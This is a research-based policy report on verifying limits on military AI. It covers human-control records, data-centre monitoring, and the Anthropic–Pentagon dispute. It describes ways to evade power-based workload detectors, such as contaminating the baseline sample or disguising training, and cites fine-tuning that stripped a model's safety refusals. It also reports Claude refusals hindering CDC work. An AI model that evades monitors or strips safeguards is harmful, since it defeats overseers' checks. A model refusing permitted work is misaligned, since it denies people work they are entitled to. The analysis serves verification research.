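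Lamberth and Scharre compare their proposed rules on the behaviour of autonomous warships with proposals that bombers should spare cities. Those proposals restrict how an air force uses its aircraft, but not the aircraft themselves. Witnesses could report a breach of such rules, but they could not tell whether a human had approved a shot. A software update can also change a weapon's behaviour overnight, so a year of compliance is weak evidence of what the weapon will do in a war.

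### Building the limit into the hardware

Engineers could try to make the forbidden change physically difficult. Lamberth and Scharre suggest storing approved code in read-only memory or using a chip designed for a single function. The drone's checkpoint, for example, could sit on a chip that rejects any order to fire that doesn't come from the pilot. The army would then have to replace the chip to remove the limit, instead of just copying a file.

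Aarne and Petrie study a more flexible version, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip would prove or enforce some claims about how the chip is used. States might use it to assure each other that their drones need a human in the loop. They describe this as "still quite speculative". An army could swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out. Its rivals would also have to check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

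A processor that only reports is easier to escape than one that also enforces, because the army can stop the reports at any time. Rivals would notice, though, and could respond in kind. Extending the idea to civilian chips would be even harder. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could reliably detect whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs.

Inspectors could also detect changes to software by storing a hash of the approved code and comparing it with a new one at the next visit. Mittelsteadt imagines a device on the weapon that makes this comparison between visits and broadcasts the result. Lamberth and Scharre warn that continuous monitoring could cause false alarms. An army might make legal improvements to its software just before a conflict, and its rivals might take the alert as a sign that it had broken the treaty. Soldiers would probably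 also object to a device that broadcasts from their drones in wartime, because an enemy could use the signal to locate the drones.

### What does a click prove?

Even if every record is genuine and a pilot pressed the button each time, the software may have made most of the choices, with the pilot approving whatever it recommended.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy allowed a "semi-autonomous" weapon to suggest targets as long as a human operator selected them. Gubrud and Altmann pointed out that the directive did not make clear what selecting a target involves. It might mean moving a cursor over one of several vehicles or, if the software offered only one target, just saying "Go".

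*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes two ideas of control in the same directive. One is a "finger on the button", where the weapon completes an attack within the time its operators intended, or else stops or asks for further instructions. The other is control by design, where engineers build a weapon so that people can exercise judgment over it. A sealed record is good evidence that a pilot pressed the button, but testing and legal review before anyone uses the weapon are the main ways to judge whether the design gave the pilot a real choice.

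Gubrud and Altmann wanted a much stricter rule. The commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. If there was any doubt about the target, the operator might have to take one deliberate action to select it and another to attack. Under that rule, an operator's click would be strong evidence that a human controlled the attack. But the rule would forbid much of what armies already do, since Small Wars Journal reports that AI-assisted targeting is in use in Ukraine and was used in the Iran war. Governments that object to the mild wording in Geneva are unlikely to accept it.

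At the Geneva talks in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots argued that people control a system only if they adequately understand what it will do where they use it. The group said this depends partly on whether the system is predictable and whether anyone can explain its decisions. A time stamp or a video of someone's hands is not evidence that the person had that understanding.

The records could still expose the worst cases. Because they include the pilot's screen, an auditor could judge whether the picture was clear enough to tell an army truck from a farmer's, and see how long the pilot had looked at it. The auditor could learn more by looking for patterns across many attacks. If a pilot approved 200 recommendations in a row, each within two seconds, it would be hard to argue that the pilot had considered them. A treaty could set a minimum viewing time, but a pilot could wait that long and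 then approve the target without thinking about it.

The control station may also be too late in the process to look for human judgment. Suppose an army's planning model identifies a building as an enemy headquarters, and an officer passes the coordinates to a pilot. The pilot finds the right building, fires and leaves a complete record. Any record of whether someone questioned the model's choice would be in the planning staff's own files, but Gubrud and Altmann's scheme puts glass boxes only at the control station and on the weapon.

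## Can monitoring chips and data centres reveal banned military work?

A drone's control station holds no record of how an army's planning model picked the target. Inspectors might learn more at the data centres where engineers train and run AI models. Researchers designed most methods for inspecting these centres for a different kind of treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) want to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and assume that governments badly want an agreement. Governments would be less eager for a ban on some military uses, and inspectors would have to find out what a model is for as well as how large it is.

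Compute, the processing power behind AI, appeals to treaty designers because it is physical. Anyone can copy software in seconds, but someone has to manufacture, ship, power and cool a chip. Scher and Thiergart describe the supply chain for AI chips as narrow and suited to monitoring, and the leading models need a great many chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves at 40 per cent of its rated speed. A training run of 10²⁵ operations that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then needs

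10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2,900 chips.

Leading companies have gone far beyond this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

The proposals for monitoring chips and data centres cover work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would confirm that the declared work matched the state's description and obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that there were no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will target the check that is easiest to evade, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence. Each could be enough to verify compliance on its own if states built it fully, but no one has yet done so.

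| Layer | What it would observe | What the host might expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Logs of the code and data a chip used | Models and code, if someone defeats the protection | Some features are on sale, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or leaving the building | The same data, unless a sealed facility analyses it | Designs |
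| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals | Little directly, though checks may involve rerunning secret work | Tests on single chips, simulations of data centres |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff know | Whatever staff reveal | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Whatever staff let slip | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Anything spies, satellites or intercepts can reach | Anything, since nobody asks permission | In use, but others may not trust the results |

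### Where are the chips?

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because engineers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The simplest method is to send inspectors to each declared data centre to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. States could start now if they agreed to let inspectors in. But inspectors would also learn the building's layout and how much computing power the host has, which would help a rival choose targets.

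Chips could instead report their own location by replying to signals from servers in known places, which would time the replies. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and letting another machine answer. This reveals only a rough location, so it exposes much less than an inspection.

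Nvidia has already built optional software that could indicate which country a chip is in, and has demonstrated it privately, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia now offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which shows owners their chips by site, checks the chips for tampering, and collects data on power, temperature and faults. Owners decide whether to install it. That suits a product meant to keep data centres running, but a state that wanted to hide its chips would not install it.

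The US Congress may require some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server company Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters need confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

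The chip industry is divided over whether tracking would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing.

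The committee's version leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that on-site audits are only one of several options, and that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the audit date can borrow chips to reach the expected count. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that on 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes tracking requirements. The House had not yet voted on it.

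Even if the bill passes, it will be an American export rule, not a system for two rivals to check each other. It would give the US government some information about chips that American companies sell abroad. It would not give China any information about the Pentagon's chips or cover chips that Chinese companies make for themselves.

### What are the chips doing?

Once inspectors have found the chips, they could audit them much as nuclear inspectors audit plutonium. A data centre would keep a log of its work, and inspectors would rerun samples of that work on computers that both sides trust. They would then check whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a banned training run.

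The accounts would have to be very accurate. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and the 10²⁵-operation run uses about 290,000 of them, or 0.8 per cent. An audit with a 1 per cent error could miss it. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, the same run would use 8 per cent of the year's chip-days and be much easier to notice. Building trusted computers is also difficult, because the host has to believe that nobody will use them to steal its models.

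Sensors could reduce the need to read anyone's code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector learned only what permitted work looked like, which in this test meant answering requests with a trained model or sitting idle, and flagged anything different. Kimpson disguised training in five ways, for example by alternating it with permitted work, and the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training. During continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

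These results are excellent, but Kimpson also found a way to defeat the detector. It needs a sample of legitimate work from the chips it will monitor, and the owner might secretly train a model while inspectors record the sample. When Kimpson added 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every period of one disguised training run. It gave no sign of the problem, and a test with undisguised training would have reassured inspectors because the detector still caught nearly all of it. The experiment also used one chip and a small model, and it did not include an owner who kept adjusting the disguise to avoid detection.

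In a real data centre, inspectors may have to measure power at the cable that feeds the whole building. Training is visible there because power use rises and falls about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which takes less power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this cycle as it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes only two readings a second, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

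They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work done in each cycle succeeded. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this variation also took roughly two to four times as much computing. However, the power readings came from a simulation, not a working data centre, and any other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

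**Network taps** would collect more direct evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre and calculating hashes of the traffic. Altmann proposes the same kind of seal for drone attacks. An inspector could later demand the original data behind a hash, and the host would send it to a sealed facility that checks whether the work followed the rules. The researchers have designed the device but not built it, and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

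Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that requires no access to code. Engineers would wire chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the volume of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would only have to examine the wiring, which makes this one of the least intrusive options.

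Chips themselves could in theory provide the best evidence. Some already have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can prove what software it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that the technology still "requires R&D" before a treaty could rely on it, partly because attackers can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use and timing. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the built-in features and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

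### Who would talk?

States could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews sooner, because neither needs new technology. An engineer may also know what a power meter can't record, such as that the customer is the air force and that the model will choose targets. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to work. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the results depend heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

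Suppose each person who knows about a banned project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

If five people know, it is about 5 per cent. Frontier training takes hundreds of staff, but a few engineers can adapt a model for a drone.

Even 1 per cent may be optimistic for a secretive state. The staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed silent for years. Fear of prison also affects everyone at once, so people don't decide independently. Baker and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers from their governments and keeping their reports narrow and private, so that an employee could tell inspectors about a breach without revealing a company's algorithms. Interviews are also risky, because a state that adopted better lie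 detectors for inspections could use them on its own citizens.

Governments already use spies and satellites, which require no treaty. A satellite can photograph a new data centre and its cooling equipment but not the work inside. A hacked email might reveal that work, but a government that publishes the email may lose its source, and other countries may suspect a forgery.

### Does any of this reveal military purpose?

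Even if inspectors had found every large data centre and could always tell when a model was being trained, they still wouldn't know whether it was learning to direct ambulances or artillery. To find out, they would need to see the training data, test the finished model or hear from someone involved.

Baker and colleagues list a possible rule that would restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes by limiting the weapons data in their training. Inspectors could enforce it against a company that trained a model mostly on artillery manuals and radar images. But a general model learns a lot about logistics, geography and military history from ordinary text, and might plan an offensive quite well without any specialised data. Testing its planning skills wouldn't show whether it was meant for military use, because the same skills are useful to a relief agency.

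The drone is much harder for compute monitoring to catch, because its software needs so little compute. Suppose the contractor's image-recognition model uses 30 billion operations to analyse a picture and about three times as many to learn from one. If engineers train it on 10 million pictures and show it each of them 100 times, they need about 10²⁰ operations. One chip could do this in

10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds,

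or just under three days. The 10²⁵-operation run takes 100,000 times as much work. The figures for the vision model are invented, but they would have to be too low by a factor of 10,000 before the job needed even 290 chips for 100 days.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Their methods leave out such work partly on purpose, because monitoring it would mean intruding on small data centres and even home computers. Few people would want inspections that broad to find a few drone contractors.

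### Why is using a model harder to see than training it?

The drone contractor retrains the software company's model rather than training one from scratch. Under the same assumptions, training on 100,000 pictures, each shown 20 times, would take one chip seven and a half minutes.

Such retraining is also among the easiest kinds to disguise. Kimpson describes two earlier experiments from 2026 that used detectors trained on examples of both permitted and banned work. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a chip's electric current, while Rahman and Tajdari used readings from sensors on the chip itself. Both detectors identified training with at least 97 per cent accuracy in ordinary conditions. They did worst against a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, a technique that adapts a model by training a small set of added parameters. Detection fell to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment and to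 between 48 and 88 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. A second test by Gargiulo and Kulp, which looks for each update to the model, raised detection to at least 98 per cent. This disguise may therefore be detectable, but only if the retraining happens on a chip with a sensor attached.

After retraining, the drone carries the model on board. Analysing 30 pictures a second would use less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the data-centre chip's capacity. A small processor can handle that, so the attack does not involve a data centre.

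The army's planning model is too large for a drone, so inspectors might have a better chance of finding it in a data centre, but a headquarters would need only a few chips to run it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time performs about 200 billion operations for each word or fragment of a word it writes. If officers generate 10 million of these a day, one chip could in theory do the work in under an hour and a half. Real systems need several chips to hold the model and use them less efficiently, but even at a hundredth of the efficiency, six chips would be enough.

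Those six chips could be in a commercial data centre that also serves banks and hospitals. Answering an officer's question about where to attack uses electricity in much the same way as answering a bank's question about fraud. The detector in Kimpson's experiment learned to treat answering requests as permitted work, so nothing in its training would lead it to flag either one.

The owner of a data centre might not know who the customer is, because an army can buy access through a contractor and only the contractor's name will appear on the bill. Trusted execution environments add to the problem by protecting a customer's code and data even from the owner of the hardware. Hospitals have good reasons to want that protection, but it means a data-centre company could truthfully tell inspectors that it did not know what its military customers were doing.

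Location tracking has a similar limitation. A chip's reported location in Malaysia can be accurate while someone in another country rents it over the internet. The December defence bill would require licences for remote access to AI chips, which suggests that American lawmakers are aware of the problem. A licence could identify who rents the chips if the customer is honest about who is behind the order, but it wouldn't show what the model is used for.

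Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a frontier model inside a heavily secured data centre, so that nobody can copy it and inspectors can watch every use. Baker and colleagues think built-in chip features and network taps might make this work even for small-scale use. The model would stay encrypted, and only approved chips could unlock it. This could expose an army that used the model for a banned purpose, but inspectors would have to examine the army's requests, which might contain its war plans. The approach also can't work for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

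Scher and Thiergart also suggest training models to refuse requests that would violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years of research. It would be most useful against blatant requests. A model asked for the fastest route between a list of map coordinates can't easily distinguish a supply convoy from an assault.

### Have export controls slowed China's military?

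American export controls are the largest existing attempt to limit military AI by limiting compute. They restrict sales to whole countries, which avoids having to tell military from civilian use. Baker and colleagues note that the controls apply to more than a dozen countries and affect harmless uses as well as military ones.

China can still obtain some powerful chips legally. In early December 2026, the US was allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The defence bill would prohibit sales of the newer Blackwell chips for 18 months. One H200 would be enough to train the vision model in the example above.

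Smuggling brings in more chips. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". His later statement is strong evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia has a commercial interest in denying it. But it doesn't show how many chips were smuggled or whether any reached the Chinese army.

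The effect on the army is much harder to measure than the leaks. An analyst would need to know which military systems China has built and which others a chip shortage has prevented or delayed. China's army doesn't publish this information. A shortage that hurts Chinese technology companies might barely affect the army, since the government can give it first claim on the remaining chips.

The controls have probably affected drones least and very large models most. They may slow military planning software indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese companies to train good models for the army to adapt. But this would delay the whole country's AI industry, and it would delay the army only to the extent that the army depends on the most advanced models.

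Baker and colleagues suggest that Washington might allow more chip sales abroad if American companies could verify how customers used the chips. The importing country would get chips in return for accepting monitors. A country that badly needs chips might agree to this for its commercial data centres. It is less likely to agree for its army, and it has less to gain the more chips it makes at home.

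### Which bans could compute monitoring support?

Compute monitoring is best suited to enforcing a limit on the size of training runs. Two governments could agree, for example, to declare any training run above a certain number of operations and let the other side check it. Inspectors would not have to decide whether the model was military. The limit would restrain the largest future models for military planning along with civilian ones. Its main political weakness is that companies would have to accept limits meant for armies. It would also need regular revision, since better algorithms let engineers build an equally good model with less compute.

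Verifying a ban on military use of a particular frontier model would be harder, but perhaps not impossible. The company would have to keep the model in monitored data centres, and the inspectorate would need a way to check requests without learning war plans. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they examined need years of research, although physical inspections could make up for some of the missing technology. Two governments might accept such monitoring for a narrow rule, such as keeping a model out of nuclear command, if each feared the other's mistakes more than it valued its own secrecy. An army that already had its own copy of the model could still ignore the rule.

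Large purchases of small processors might provide a little evidence of work on autonomous drones. If a drone manufacturer orders 100,000 modules of the kind found in the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia, inspectors could ask what they are for. But the manufacturer could reply, perhaps truthfully, that the modules help drones hold their course when jamming cuts the radio link.

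## Can companies and universities hold limits that their government rejects?

An inspector at a data centre would struggle to tell whether a question came from an army officer or a bank. The company that built the model may be better placed to limit military use, because it has often signed a contract with the army and can refuse to sign the next one. Companies build nearly all the leading models, so a few refusals might restrain an army without any treaty.

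In 2026, the American company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and in September a federal appeals court let the exclusion stand.

### What can a supplier control?

A supplier has five main ways to enforce a limit, and most of them weaken as the model moves further from its own servers.

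| Means | On the supplier's servers | On a classified network | Once the army holds a copy it can modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Binding, and the supplier may notice a breach | Binding, but the supplier may never see a breach | Binding on paper only |
| Refusals trained into the model | Work if the model recognises the request | Same | The army can train them away |
| Usage monitoring | Works | Works only if the army shares the results | None |
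| Staff on site | Unnecessary | Need security clearance and see what the army lets them see | Can object but not block |
| Withdrawal of service | Immediate | May only stop new versions | Only stops new versions and support |

Anthropic had very little control over Claude Gov, the version of Claude it makes for national security agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ban on autonomous warfare existed only as a contract term. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic also could not read the prompts, change a model once it was in place, or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude Gov to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic probably could not have detected it.

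Refusals are different because they apply wherever the model is used. In 2025 they hindered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But a model can refuse a banned request only if it detects the purpose. Refusals are also easy to remove. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

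Withdrawal works best when the supplier owns the servers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere before the cutoff. Microsoft was also refusing a foreign government, which had far less power to punish it than its own government does.

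### From two limits to a blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was a willing military supplier, and its terms for the Pentagon already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. Such a clause lets a government use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose, including in any autonomous weapon that complies with humanitarian law and American law.

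Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in the court record, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

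The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary, had described Anthropic as hostile in a memo on 2 March. On the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

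OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The terms it published let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract fixes those policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting them. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomy permits autonomous weapons with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate.

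OpenAI relied more on engineering than Anthropic had. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software, and involve staff with security clearances. A drone flying through jamming may lose its connection to a model in the cloud, so the cloud-only rule could prevent some uses that a contract would only forbid. In an internal memo that leaked soon afterwards, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, and outsiders can't check his claim because they can't see how the system works on a classified network.

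### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is that voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, whereas nobody elected Amodei. The appeals court's majority agreed that the president and defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" of military AI, as quoted in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

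This argument has some force even for people who like Anthropic's two limits, because another company could use the same power to demand that an army fight more aggressively, or to favour a foreign customer. But it mainly supports buying from someone else. It is also awkward for anyone who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, since elected governments are among those refusing to negotiate one.

The second argument is that a supplier could interfere with an operation. A precedent outside AI came in 2022, when Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. The Pentagon said that something similar had begun to happen with Claude. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the model's role in a military operation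 abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software.

Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to the use. Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If they did propose that, officers understandably disliked it, because a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

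Anthropic based its case mostly on reliability. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. The company offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer told the appeals court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

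### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including one that the government had punished the company for its speech. She also found that the law in her case, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, did not apply to Anthropic. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Lin saw little sign that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened to declare the company essential and agencies were starting to use its newer model, Mythos.

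The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a 2018 federal purchasing law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law requires no bad motive. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped tasks that government users requested.

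The two courts were closer on the technical facts than their rulings suggest. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has it. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points are correct. A supplier in Anthropic's position can't stop an operation already under way, but it can decide what its future models will refuse to do, as long as the military still wants them.

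Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court. Henderson thought the majority had treated the honest enforcement of a contract as a security threat. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

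Her reading of the statute seems more natural, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that what members of Congress said about the law also points to a narrower purpose. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, when it could have copied "an adversary" from the older law.

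If the majority's reading stands, suppliers face a problem whichever way they set a limit. If the limit exists only in a contract, they can't check whether it is being followed. Building it into the model works better, but the government can treat that as grounds for exclusion.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

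A victory would protect Anthropic's business more than its limits. Even Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. A supplier can win at most the right to refuse without punishment, and the army can still buy from another supplier that agrees to its terms.

### Did other suppliers defeat the limit?

Hegseth had told Amodei at their meeting that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's agreement supported this claim within days. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with several more companies, including Google and Microsoft, to put their technology on classified networks.

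A supplier's limit restrains an army only if every capable supplier holds it. Suppose five companies make models good enough for a task, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent.

So the army would find a willing seller about two times in three. The numbers are invented, and real companies don't decide independently. If one company refuses and suffers no harm, its rivals can refuse more easily. The blacklisting of Anthropic made refusing harder. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Rivals also stood to gain its contracts.

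Substitution did not remove the limit completely. OpenAI published restrictions on the same two subjects, which it might not have done if Anthropic hadn't made them famous. OpenAI's restrictions are weaker than Anthropic's, though. They forbid autonomous weapons only where existing rules already require human control, so they add no limit on these weapons for an army that follows those rules.

Even the exclusion did not fully separate Claude from weapons work. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system (reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, on the law firm site *Wiley Connect*). In principle, a programmer could use Claude to help write a drone's targeting code, and neither Anthropic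 nor the model would detect this unless the request made its purpose plain.

The refusal does not seem to have taken away any military capability. Anthropic itself said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, so the company was withholding something it did not think it could yet supply. The Pentagon also doesn't need a large language model to make a drone autonomous, since a small vision model is enough. The six-month phase-out suggests that replacing Claude would take substantial work, but mostly in the permitted uses, such as intelligence analysis. The refusal may have delayed those uses more than autonomous weapons.

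### Google's pledge and its staff

Google had made a broader promise eight years earlier, not to design or deploy AI for weapons. In 2017 it had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project in 2018, and around a dozen resigned. Google included the promise in the AI principles it published that year, and let the contract lapse in 2019.

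The protest clearly changed Google's behaviour but had much less effect on Project Maven, which continued with other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became one of the most important, and its Maven Smart System now helps American forces find and select targets. Google's departure may have slowed the programme and deprived it of some good engineers, but nobody outside the programme has shown how much difference this made.

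In February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. A company can withdraw such a promise at any time, without the consent of a treaty partner. Google did not have to give notice or explain what had become safer since 2018.

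Employees were the strongest constraint on Google in 2018, partly because skilled AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. They have had less success since. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities, and a brief puts much less pressure on an employer than a resignation does. Both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon that year.

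Staff action also depends on people knowing what they are working on. The Maven protest began after word of the contract spread inside Google. In the drone example, the software company's engineers may never learn that a contractor retrained their model.

### Licences that nobody can enforce

An open-weight model is the hardest kind for a supplier to control, because anyone can download its trained parameters. The developer may attach a licence that bans military use but doesn't know who has a copy.

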